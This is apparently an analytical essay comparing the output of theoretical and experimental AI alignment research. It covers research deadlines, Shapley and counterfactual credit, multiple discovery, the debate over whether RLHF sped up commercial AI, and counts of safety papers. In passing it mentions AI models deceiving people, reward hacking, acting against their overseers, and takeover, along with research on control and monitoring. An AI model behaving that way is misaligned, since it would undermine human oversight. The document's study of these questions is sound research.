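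Extra time would most help research that is slow to produce results. In the example, if governments moved the deadline from five years away to ten, the share of pending theoretical results that arrived in time would rise from 28 to 49 per cent, while the share of experimental results would rise only from 92 to 99 per cent. Someone who expects a successful pause in AI development should therefore place more value on theoretical work than someone who expects the same technical progress without a pause.

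A late result might still have some value. Catastrophe may not follow as soon as very capable AI exists, and people could still use the theory on later systems. An unfinished theory could also give automated researchers a better starting point. An evaluator can therefore count late results at a fraction of their full value instead of at zero. At half value, theory's yield with a five-year deadline would be about 0.27, slightly higher than experiment's again. The choice of fraction affects the comparison as much as the forecast does, and there is little evidence for any particular number.

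AI systems may also shorten the delay itself, especially in mathematics, where they have improved quickly and software can check a formal proof. Resolution is betting on this. How much AI helps depends on how long each stage of the work takes. Suppose the 15-year average consists of nine years to find definitions and proofs and six to turn them into something developers use. If AI made the first stage three times as fast, the total would fall to nine years. With a deadline ten years away, the share of results arriving in time would rise from 49 to about 67 per cent.

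The second stage may be harder to speed up. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that moving an idea from science into technology, and then into use, depended heavily on personal contact. Kostoff (1994), in *Assessing Research Impact*, concluded that people must build up advanced knowledge in many fields before anyone can combine it into an innovation. Producing theorems faster wouldn't provide the rest of that knowledge. Theorists also can't use proof-checking software to determine whether a definition of agency captures what makes an AI dangerous.

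The same AI progress could bring the deadline closer. If it halved both the average delay and the time remaining, the share of results that arrived in time wouldn't change. If it cut the average delay from 15 years to nine but moved the deadline from ten years away to five, the share would fall from 49 to 43 per cent, even though theorists would be working much faster.

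## Dividing credit for shared results

Useful safety techniques seldom come from one person. A theorist may pose the problem, one laboratory may get a method to work and another may put it into a product. To compare the output of theory and experiment, an evaluator has to divide credit for the result among these contributors. Some evaluators divide credit for a paper equally among the organisations that wrote it, but this method doesn't account for whether the others could have succeeded without a particular contributor.

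### Two rules for a joint result

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the contributor. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

$$\text{credit of } i = V(\text{world}) - V(\text{world without } i)$$

These credits needn't add up to the value of the result. Suppose a technique worth 100 needs both a theorist, T, and a laboratory, A. The technique wouldn't exist if either were missing, so T and A each get 100 units of credit, for a total of 200.

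The credits can also add up to less than the result is worth. If either of two theorists could have supplied the idea and either of two laboratories could have built it, removing any one of the four would have changed nothing, so all four contributors get zero credit for a technique worth 100.

If the technique instead needs T and either of two laboratories, A or B, T's counterfactual credit is 100, and A and B get nothing. The credits happen to add up to the right total, but the laboratories still mattered, since there would be no technique if both had closed.

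The Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, is a rule that divides a joint result by averaging each contributor's added value over every order in which they could have joined. For contributor *i* it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* contributors, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the value that group could produce alone. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *i*. With three contributors there are only six orders, so it is easy to write them out:

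| Order of joining | T adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| T, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, T, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, T | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, T, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, T | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | about 67 | about 17 | about 17 |

The theorist gets most of the credit because nobody else could have filled that role, but the laboratories get some too. Shapley values add up to the total, and contributors who add the same amount get the same credit, as EA Forum's *Shapley values* notes. *Shapley values an introductory example* describes a card game in which three players' joint hand is worth 300 points and their values add up to 300, so no point counts twice. Shapley values also avoid the two failures above. When T and A are both necessary, they get 50 each, and when there are two interchangeable theorists and two interchangeable laboratories, all four get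 25.

The division of credit still depends on who counts as a contributor. With nine interchangeable laboratories instead of two, T would get 90 and each laboratory about 1. If the evaluator treats A and B as a single contributor, the split between theory and experiment changes from 67–33 to 50–50, even though the work is the same. Adding an indispensable chip supplier to the original three would reduce T's share to 42 and each laboratory's to 8.

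For comparing whole fields, it seems more sensible to treat all the contributors on each side as one group, because the question is what would be missing if all the theory or all the experiments had never happened. An evaluator comparing organisations should count each laboratory separately. In both cases, the evaluator has to settle the list of contributors before calculating credit, because choosing it afterwards could be another way to favour one result.

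### What each rule is good for

Which rule for dividing credit leads to better choices depends on whether the other people have already made their decisions. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* therefore goes too far in describing the Shapley value as the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate.

Suppose two funders can either jointly fund a project worth 15, which needs money from both, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each expects the other to join, each counts the full 15 as its counterfactual credit for joining, which is more than 10. They both join and produce 15, when they could have produced 20 separately. The Shapley rule gives each of them only 7.5 for the joint project, so each gets more credit for funding a separate one, which is also the better outcome overall.

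But if one funder has already paid and can't get the money back, the other can produce 15 units by joining or 10 by staying out. Joining is the right choice, and naively applying the Shapley rule would waste 5 units. Counterfactual credit suits one person deciding what to do while everyone else's choices are fixed. The Shapley value is better for dividing a prize or comparing track records, where the shares have to add up to the total.

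Neither rule forecasts the results of the next grant. T's 67 units are credit for a technique that already exists, and T may have no more ideas. Laboratory A received zero counterfactual credit because B could have replaced it, but A may be the only laboratory with the equipment for the next experiment.

Funders who rely on past credit can also end up supporting work that doesn't need their money. To choose the next grant, they need to know the marginal yield, which is how much more the work would produce with their money than without it. A project that saves three lives may look better than one that saves a single life, but if another donor is almost certain to pay for the first, a new donor should choose the second. Similarly, a grant would add little to an alignment experiment that a company will run anyway.

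### Credit as time gained

The examples so far assume that a missing contributor leaves a permanent gap. Usually somebody else would have made the same discovery later, so the first discoverer's contribution is to make it available sooner. If a technique prevents 10 units of harm for every year it is in use, the discoverer's counterfactual credit is 10 if others would have found it a year later, and 80 if they would have needed eight years. But if the technique stops being useful after five years, finding it eight years early is worth only 50.

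The time gained depends on how many others are looking for the same result. Suppose each rival group has a steady 10 per cent chance per year of finding it. One rival would take ten years on average, while the first of ten independent rivals would take about one. A theorist with almost no competitors can therefore gain far more time than an experimenter in a crowded area, but the gain only matters if somebody can use the result before a rival would have found it.

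In the 1961 paper *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, the sociologist Robert Merton called a discovery that several people make independently a "multiple" and one that only one person makes a "singleton". He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so it is the singletons that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his better cases. Many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again, which comes close to testing what happens when the discoverer is removed.

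Merton also pointed out that scientists worry about being first because they expect rivals. Many discoveries that appear to have been made only once might have been made again if early publication hadn't prevented it. In the historian Brooke's account of Merton's argument, someone else would have proposed natural selection if Darwin hadn't, and Alfred Russel Wallace very nearly did so first.

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that the history of science contains thousands of multiple discoveries. He cited a list of about 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. He also found that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery over several centuries without developing it much further.

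A list of duplicates doesn't show how often discoveries are duplicated, however. A list of 150 cases would be 15 per cent of a thousand important discoveries but only 1.5 per cent of ten thousand. The count may be too low, because scientists tend to abandon a problem once they hear that someone has solved it. It may also be too high, because the person compiling the list decides whether two findings are similar enough to count as the same discovery. Later researchers built chance models of discovery that all reproduced the same pattern of double, triple and larger multiples, but gave different estimates of how many possible discoveries nobody ever makes. An evaluator would need that number to say that a missing idea would have turned up anyway.

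The time before someone finds a result again can vary widely, even for the same result. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published the classification of semiregular tilings, which are patterns that cover a flat surface with more than one kind of regular polygon and look the same at every corner. Paul Robin published it again 268 years later, in 1887, followed by Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Kepler was very early, but this did little to help the people who had to work the classification out again.

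Merton thought discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. For alignment, the amount of attention a problem gets matters more than any general rate of simultaneous discovery. Few people were working on the early theory of AI risk, so a missing contributor might have left a gap for years. Many companies want a chatbot that follows instructions, so they would have had a strong reason to fill a gap in that research.

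### Training from human feedback

The best-documented argument about credit in alignment concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and assessed its effects in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano's reasons for starting were largely conceptual. He had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He also expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model that had behaved well could start acting against its overseers too quickly for them to respond. He wanted researchers to work on these problems, but most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had no interest in doing so because they thought training on expensive human judgements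 was impractical.

Many people besides Christiano contributed. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real human feedback from the start instead of beginning with a simulation. Geoffrey Irving led the larger team that completed the first project on language models in 2019, and Ryan Lowe later led the effort to apply the results in production. Any division of credit between theory and experiment has to split Christiano's own share, because he supplied an argument and then ran experiments to follow it up.

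Christiano thinks the work was valuable mainly because researchers need a basic solution before they can make progress on harder problems. Without one, they can't check which predicted failures occur, and sceptics can reply that nobody has tried the obvious method. Debate and several other proposals use the same ingredients. Researchers also learned from the work how to turn a complicated alignment idea into something that runs.

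#### Would it have come anyway?

Christiano agrees that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. He thinks John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. The most prominent critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong. He replied that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up an RLHF pipeline before ChatGPT. He didn't count Anthropic, which had one, because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He didn't accept Schulman as an independent rival either, since Schulman had safety motives and might have listened to an argument against the work.

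This is the right kind of evidence. A second team counts as a multiple discovery only if it would have done the work without the first, and Anthropic's team clearly isn't an unambiguous example. Still, the absence of a rival pipeline over a couple of years can't show that one would never have appeared. The evidence better supports the view that the first team brought the result forward by perhaps a few years than the view that nobody else would ever have produced it.

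Another commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* used replaceability to argue against Christiano. If others would have done the RLHF research anyway, it had no net effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

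He is right about that, but anyone who claims credit for the years of benefit also has to accept blame for the years of harm. If RLHF arrived two years early and each year brought 3 units of benefit and 2 of harm, the net credit is 2. With 5 units of harm a year, it is −4. A shorter gap reduces total benefit and total harm but never changes which is larger, so arguing that a harmful result would have happened anyway can make it less important but can't make it good.

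This symmetry would fail if the early version was better than what would have replaced it, or if one side couldn't use the extra time. Christiano thinks the early version pushed people towards something cleaner and more flexible than the alternatives. The second possibility hurts his case, as he acknowledges. He had expected debate and methods that break tasks into parts to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers who had waited for larger models might have lost little. To the extent that commercial developers could use RLHF straight away, the early start helped them more than it helped the safety work that was supposed to follow.

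#### Did it mainly speed up commercial AI?

Habryka's larger complaint was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released shortly before the exchange. In his comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion in additional investment would have, and he attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more than RLHF, because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He argued that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

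OpenAI had released one model with supervised training on highly rated answers and a successor with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, but other participants noted that the successor might also have had different training data, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Habryka then pointed to Sydney, the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. One outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and ended up with a badly behaved product. Someone replied that the problem was poor training, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. One participant suggested that RLHF improves a model's good answers only a little but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, the benefit is hard to separate from the harm, because preventing bad answers makes a model both safer to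 use and easier to sell.

Christiano also objected to the way Habryka was assigning credit. Investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, the invention of the transformer and much else. Christiano argued that if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed 100 per cent.

As another commenter pointed out, that is not necessarily a mistake, because counterfactual credits can add up to more than the whole. Large effects can also coexist for a statistical reason. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, then a hundred independent causes could each shift it by about $10 billion, because their variances add up and their sizes don't:

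$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed. Habryka was thinking of total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that without the ChatGPT release, artificial general intelligence would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the extra money to go more directly into advanced AI and partly because he feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

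These estimates are for a product's effect, only part of which is due to RLHF. Christiano later made a "wild" guess that his own involvement in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All of these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but they at least give others specific figures to dispute.

### When progress counts against an agenda

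In the yield formula, harm is an output with a negative value. The evaluator multiplies it by the agenda's share of the credit, and has to calculate that share by the same rule as for a useful technique. It would be unfair to give researchers Shapley shares of the benefits but full counterfactual responsibility for the damage.

Suppose an evaluator credits some empirical work with 10 units of safety benefit and subtracts the harm from faster AI progress. If each week of speed-up does 1 unit of harm, the net output is 9.5 for a speed-up of half a week and 4 for a speed-up of six weeks. At 3 units a week, the results are 8.5 and −8. A disagreement about the size of the speed-up therefore matters more when each week does more harm, and it can determine whether the net output is positive or negative.

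*A note about differential technological development* gives a reason to value time highly. Some alignment research is serial, meaning that one step can't begin until people have understood the last. If the field has to rethink the problem three times, it would struggle to do so in five years, however many people join. Two units of alignment progress may then not justify one unit of capabilities progress, if the alignment work could have waited and the years lost to faster capabilities progress can't be replaced.

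Christiano places less value on time in the early years. He expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers have systems that are much closer to being dangerous, because only those will show realistic forms of deception and reward hacking. Few people were doing anything to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. He also argues that holding back progress early on leads to faster and more abrupt progress later, which would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

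How much someone values time before advanced AI arrives is closely tied to their view of theory. Someone who thinks alignment needs a long chain of conceptual advances will value theory more, and will also subtract more from experimental agendas for each week they accelerate AI development. Someone who expects the decisive work to happen late, on real systems, will value theory less and subtract less for acceleration. The two adjustments therefore shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence for either side.

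There is also a general argument that the subtraction must be small. Safety researchers are a tiny fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up. If they account for 1 per cent of the effort and are as good at accelerating AI as everyone else, they speed the field up by less than four days a year. But their work may be closer to the most advanced systems than ordinary commercial research. If this makes them three times as effective at accelerating AI, the figure is about 11 days. This is a reasonable starting point, but the effect of a single influential technique could be far from the average.

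Any harm that theoretical work contributes to should also be subtracted from its credit, even though theorists don't build AI systems. Early arguments about AI risk helped to interest people in advanced AI, and on a loose reading, the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all followed from efforts to draw attention to extreme risks. If theory gets credit for the safety researchers it inspired, it should also get some of the blame for these companies. How much blame again depends on replaceability, because others might have founded similar companies a little later.

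The numbers look better for ordinary newcomers. Career data from MATS, the mentoring programme, show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities work. One person there guessed that it would take 10 to 100 more capabilities researchers to cancel out the benefit of one more safety researcher, which would make the programme's net effect strongly positive. But that guess is about the median researcher, and a ratio of jobs doesn't account for the possibility that a movement's largest effect may come from the one recruit in a thousand who founds a leading AI company.

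### Founders and the work that follows

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which describes the danger of training a powerful model through human feedback on many different tasks. In the comments, she and Habryka argued about how much credit theory and experiment deserve.

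Cotra expected the vast majority of the technical work still needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical, measured either by hours or by credit for reducing the risk. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research. The main exception was the Alignment Research Center's work, and she disclosed a "massive conflict of interest", since she is married to its founder, Christiano. She also thought there was less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many experimenters didn't share her view of the main difficulties.

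Habryka agreed that a lot of empirical work would be needed eventually. But he thought the previous five years of it had mainly advanced capabilities, with approximately no progress on alignment outside research on making models transparent. He was also puzzled that Cotra could be unenthusiastic about theory. He said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing and Evan Hubinger's work on models that develop goals of their own had established the problem and explained why it was hard, and that they were presumably part of the reason she worked on it.

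Cotra accepted that this early work had made a big difference by bringing the problem to people's attention sooner. But she compared the people who did it to the founders of a company, who tend to end up with about 10 per cent of the shares once the company has grown large. She thought theory's share of the credit would likewise shrink as other people did the rest of the work. She also valued the work that described the problem a lot more than much of MIRI's later mathematical work on solving it.

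Cotra's figure of 10 per cent for founders illustrates the two credit rules. If a founder and nine later contributors are all indispensable, the Shapley value gives each of them 10 per cent, and counterfactual credit gives each of them 100 per cent. If the founder is indispensable but any one of the nine others would have been enough, the founder's Shapley share is 90 per cent. Cotra's figure therefore fits a case where the later contributors are about as hard to replace as the founder. Real founders reach their percentage by selling shares to investors, so it reflects bargaining as well as contribution.

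A group with a small share of the credit can still have achieved a lot per person. If the early theorists deserve 10 per cent of the credit and used 2 per cent of the person-years, they achieved more than five times as much per person-year as everyone else. The amount they contributed can also grow while their share falls, since a tenth of a result worth 500 is more than the whole of one worth 10. Another commenter supported Cotra by comparing the work on optics before and after 1800, but the later work would add up to more even if each later physicist had achieved less. Cotra's argument is about where most of the total will come from, and it doesn't show that early theory was a poor use of people.

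Habryka's defence of theory has the opposite weakness. Identifying the problem may have been one of the best uses of anyone's time, but people can only do it once. Its success is evidence that early theory had a high average yield, but it shows little about how much another theorist would have added in 2022. Cotra was talking mostly about the value of adding theorists, so Habryka's best examples didn't address her point.

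His verdict on experiments also looks worse now if usable techniques count. Developers have since adopted probes that catch dangerous requests and training methods that measurably reduce misbehaviour. Transparency research, the area he exempted, has had mixed results, including the disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders. Someone who cares only about the worst case could still say that none of this addresses the real problem, but they would have to judge theory by the same standard.

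Habryka added that he hadn't learned much from the papers of several leading empirical researchers. A reply in the same discussion argued that this might be the wrong test. Having AI systems criticise each other's answers could make human oversight more reliable, and somebody has to develop the skills and infrastructure for it early, even if the first papers contain no striking ideas. Similarly, a company benefits from better management even if outsiders learn nothing from reading about it. By this standard, an evaluator should check whether later teams built on the methods, which is possible but takes longer than reading the papers.

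Cotra called it a matter of semantics whether the early writing was theoretical research or advocacy for the importance of a problem. That may be true for her own argument, but a comparison of theoretical and empirical output depends on the answer. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky count as theorists, theory gets credit for much of the field's existence, along with any blame for the companies. Otherwise, theory gets credit only for the later mathematics, and its record looks much smaller.

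## What counts of papers and citations show

Published counts of alignment research weight every paper or citation equally, which avoids most of the problems of judging value and assigning credit. The results still depend on which papers are included, and changing the inclusion criteria can reverse a trend or a ranking.

### Which papers qualify

An early count comes from a bibliographic database released in 2020, built partly to help donors judge organisations. Its core is about 360 formal publications from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on the safety of very advanced AI. The compilers included a paper only if concern about such AI had motivated it, and left it out if its authors would probably have written it anyway. They divided credit for each paper equally among the organisations that had supported it.

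The 17 organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of 32 per cent. Across all organisations, the number fell only from 92 to 82. When the compilers included blog posts, it rose from 125 to 161. So whether the field seemed to be shrinking or growing depended on whether an evaluator counted posts. The rise isn't very reliable, because a typical post is a smaller piece of research than a paper and the compilers had collected posts haphazardly. They couldn't explain the fall in papers, though the pandemic, missing entries and a move towards posts were all possible causes. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

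Whether a count includes forum posts matters a great deal for theorists, who often publish on forums. At least half of the ten outputs that Arb Research lists under agent foundations for 2025 are posts.

Even for formal papers, the year can be misleading, because the database's compilers dated published articles by their publication, not by their first appearance as preprints. By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default, and apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries were papers that had first appeared as preprints several years earlier, one of them in 2017 or earlier. The same rule can lower an earlier year's total when a journal later publishes one of that year's preprints.

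The motivation rule caused a dispute. A machine-learning researcher noticed that the database included one paper on making image classifiers robust but left out another from the same year with the same first author and four times as many citations. The main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. The researcher also imagined a small team at MIRI writing papers on neural-network verification (using proofs to check how a network behaves) that got little attention from academics. The database would probably have included those papers, although it left out an early paper that helped start a busy academic field on the same problem.

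One of the compilers replied that the imaginary MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either. But he wasn't an expert, and he found a paper's relevance much easier to see when the paper stated its connection to advanced AI. The count therefore favors researchers who state their motives. Most alignment theorists do, since they would have little other reason to study the problem, whereas an experimenter can present alignment work as ordinary machine learning.

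### What the conferences accept

A much larger count, from 2026, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model classified all 55,794 papers they had accepted since 2019 by title and abstract, and labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

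The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Interpretability has 657 papers, training for alignment has 457 and scalable oversight has 164. Agent foundations has only 27, or about 1.2 per cent, and control has 9.

Agent foundations has three times as many conference papers as control, but these numbers don't reliably measure productivity, because the ranking reverses when preprints and posts are counted too. Arb Research lists 22 outputs for control in a single year and 10 for agent foundations. Control is a fairly new agenda, but that explains little of its lower conference count, because 91 per cent of the conference safety papers date from 2024 or later.

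Two other explanations seem more likely. Each paper gets only one topic, so a paper about monitoring an untrusted model could go under "monitoring", which has 53 papers. And much safety research appears in workshops, reports and blog posts that its authors never submit to the main conferences.

The conferences accept between 20 and 30 per cent of submissions, and their reviewers usually want measured results and comparisons with existing methods. An interpretability paper with a new technique and a benchmark fits these expectations much better than a definition of agency with no experiment or a long argument about how a developer should organise its safeguards. Theorists who prove a theorem can also submit it to conferences on learning theory or theoretical computer science, which this count doesn't cover. The number of accepted papers from an agenda therefore depends on how well its work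 suits these conferences as well as on how much its researchers produce.

The model reads only titles and abstracts, which causes other errors. Authors who think reviewers dislike talk of AI risk may leave it out of the abstract, and the model can miss a relevant paper. Others can add a sentence about safety to an ordinary paper, and the model may count it. The topics also group papers by subject rather than method, so a proof about learning from human preferences would probably go under alignment training. The 27 papers on agent foundations are therefore not a count of all the theoretical papers.

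The counts for small topics are especially sensitive to sorting errors, because the model sorted 53,466 papers that weren't about safety. If it had wrongly put one in 2,000 of them under agent foundations, that would have produced about 27 papers, as many as the topic has. The same number of errors would change the interpretability total by about 4 per cent.

Most of the people who write safety papers are not in the field's headcounts. Only about 600 of the safety papers have a confirmed link to a dedicated safety organisation, training programme or funder. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, 150 had such a link. Dividing all 999 safety papers from 2026 by the 620 FTEs in the headcount described earlier would give 1.6 papers per person, but most of those papers came from people outside the headcount. Using only the 150 linked papers gives about 0.24.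 Neither figure is a good estimate of productivity, because the headcount is from 2025 and some of the linked papers have authors whose only connection was a grant from a safety funder.

Rankings of organisations depend on how papers are credited. When each paper counts only for the organisation that led it, the mentoring programme MATS comes first with 48 papers and Google DeepMind third with 42. When having one author on a paper is enough for credit, Google DeepMind has 107. The compilers were also more generous to training programmes, which could count as the lead because of an acknowledgement, while a company counted only if its own authors led the work.

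### Listed outputs per person

Arb Research's review is the only one of these counts that gives both outputs and estimated staff for many separate agendas, so it is the most tempting source for directly comparing theory and experiment.

The reviewers searched a year of preprints and forum posts, followed the papers of about 120 researchers and collected around 3,300 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted these before people went through the results by hand. According to the *Methodology* page, ten friends in AI safety read the draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. The reviewers think they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems people can already write a paper about, which puts early theory at a disadvantage. They also warn that a paper or researcher's absence from the review isn't strong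 evidence of irrelevance.

Dividing listed outputs by estimated staff gives the following results. Activation engineering, in the sixth row, is the agenda that covers steering.

| Agenda | Listed outputs | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic explanations | 5 | 1–10 | 0.5–5 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 | 0.44–4.4 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 44 | 50–100 | 0.44–0.88 |
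| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 5–10 | 0.4–0.8 |
| Activation engineering | 15 | 20–100 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Safeguards during use | 6 | 100 or more | at most 0.06 |

A theoretical agenda ranks above most of the experimental ones. The agenda that includes Constitutional Classifiers, which developers have put into products, ranks last by a wide margin. The ranges for heuristic explanations and control are so wide that either could rank above or below the learning-theoretic agenda. Agent foundations and debate aren't in the table because the reviewers gave no headcount for them.

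These ratios don't measure yield, partly because the items counted differ enormously in value. One of the six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda is a page that collects forum posts under a tag, and one of the five for heuristic explanations is a critic's account of the obstacles the agenda faces. Without these two items, the learning-theoretic agenda would have about 1.7 outputs per FTE and heuristic explanations would have 0.4 to 4. The experimental lists have similar problems. The list for tests of capabilities includes a funder's $40 million call for proposals, and the list for attacks on current models includes at least two works twice.

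A safeguards output would need to be worth at least 33 times as much as a learning-theoretic one for the two agendas to have the same yield. Whether it is worth that much depends largely on how hard the evaluator expects alignment to be.

Safeguards staff also spend much of their time building, running and repairing systems, so publications are only a small part of what they produce. If 90 of 100 people worked on the systems and the other ten wrote the six papers, the group would have 0.6 papers per writer. The work of the 90 would still have value, but measuring it would require something other than a publication count.

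The way the reviewers compiled the lists makes small agendas look more productive per person. The reviewers had about two hours for each entry, so they could find nearly everything from a tiny group but only a selection from a large one. They head each list "Some outputs". Suppose everybody in the field produces one output a year, and the reviewers find the first ten from each agenda and a fifth of the rest. An agenda with three people would have three listed outputs, or one per person. An agenda with 100 people would have 28, or 0.28 per person, even though its staff were just as productive.

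Small agendas also look more productive because the reviewers moved any agenda without public output that year out of the main list. A one-person agenda in the main list must therefore have at least one output per FTE. If ten theorists each worked alone on an agenda, with a 30 per cent chance of publishing something in a given year, about three would appear in the list. Each of those would have a ratio of at least 1, while the average for all ten would be nearer 0.3. Large agendas almost always publish something, so the exclusion hardly affects them.

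Readers also found plain errors. In the entry for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, someone from the company reported that all three listed titles were made up, though each linked to a real work with a different title. A listed critique didn't exist, and its link was a placeholder. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the errors and didn't know how many other entries had the same problem. The reviewers corrected the titles. The number of outputs stayed at three, but the false titles would have misled anyone who used them to judge the value of the work.

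Trends between editions are no more reliable than the ratios. The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360. They say they searched more thoroughly, and this must account for most of the increase to 800.

The review and the conference count also disagree about theory as a whole. The review lists 65 entries under "Theory", including repeats, or about 8 per cent of its outputs. Theorists make up between 2 and 5 per cent of the staff in the earlier headcount, so by the review's measure they produce more than their share. In the conference count, agent foundations is the only topic named after a kind of theory, and it makes up 1.2 per cent of the total, which is less than theorists' share of staff. Some theoretical papers must be under other topics.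 About 20 such papers would bring theorists up to the lower estimate of their share of staff, and nearly 90 would bring them up to the upper estimate. Whether theorists look more or less productive than average therefore depends partly on whether forum posts count.

### What the developers publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), counts papers from only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers came from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, which the team searched for papers with certain words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. The team found 80 papers and assigned each to a single category.

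| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Safety of several interacting AIs | 0 |
| Control | 0 |

The closest category to theory is safety by design, with 2.5 per cent of the papers. But Delaney and colleagues put debate under human feedback, so any proofs about debate would count there. A language model that they used as a check had labelled a paper on discovering agents as interpretability, but they moved it to safety by design, where it makes up half of the category.

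A fault in the code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, which summarises that version, gives a total of 61. The correction added 19 papers, an increase of 31 per cent.

Even the corrected count missed a lot. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the mapping, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the mapping had missed about half of his team's output at Google DeepMind during the period. He listed three papers, two more that would qualify under a broad definition, and two blog posts similar in quality to Anthropic work that was included. Oscar Delaney explained that most of the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link from the company's website. He had accepted each company's own view of what was a paper, and Anthropic called its short research updates papers.

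Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 19 to 26, still below the 31 for human feedback. But Conmy thought the definition of human feedback was very broad, covering almost any paper on later-stage training that mentioned aligning something. With a narrower definition, interpretability could easily rank above human feedback.

Delaney and colleagues also knew that companies don't publish some of their safety research. Sometimes staff don't want to spend time writing a paper. Publishing a defence can also help attackers get around it, and publishing a method that makes a model both safer and more useful can help competitors. Interpretability research carries fewer of these risks than some research on attacks, so it will make up a larger share of published safety research than of all the safety research companies do.

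Companies also have commercial reasons to fund work on human feedback, so its 31 papers may mainly reflect that funding. Without knowing the budget for each approach, nobody can tell from this count which one produced the most per researcher.

The zero for control covers only work by the three companies up to July 2024. Much of the early control research came from Redwood Research, which is not one of them. By late 2025, Arb Research named all three companies among those working on control, so a funder who had taken the zero as a sign that the agenda was unproductive would have been wrong within about a year.

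*Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies. That is almost 15 times as many as Delaney and colleagues found. Covering two more companies can't explain a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from the broader subject and a different way of collecting papers. Strauss and colleagues also describe companies keeping more of their findings internal and moving research teams closer to product teams. If they are right, a company's published total could fall even while its safety staff were doing more.

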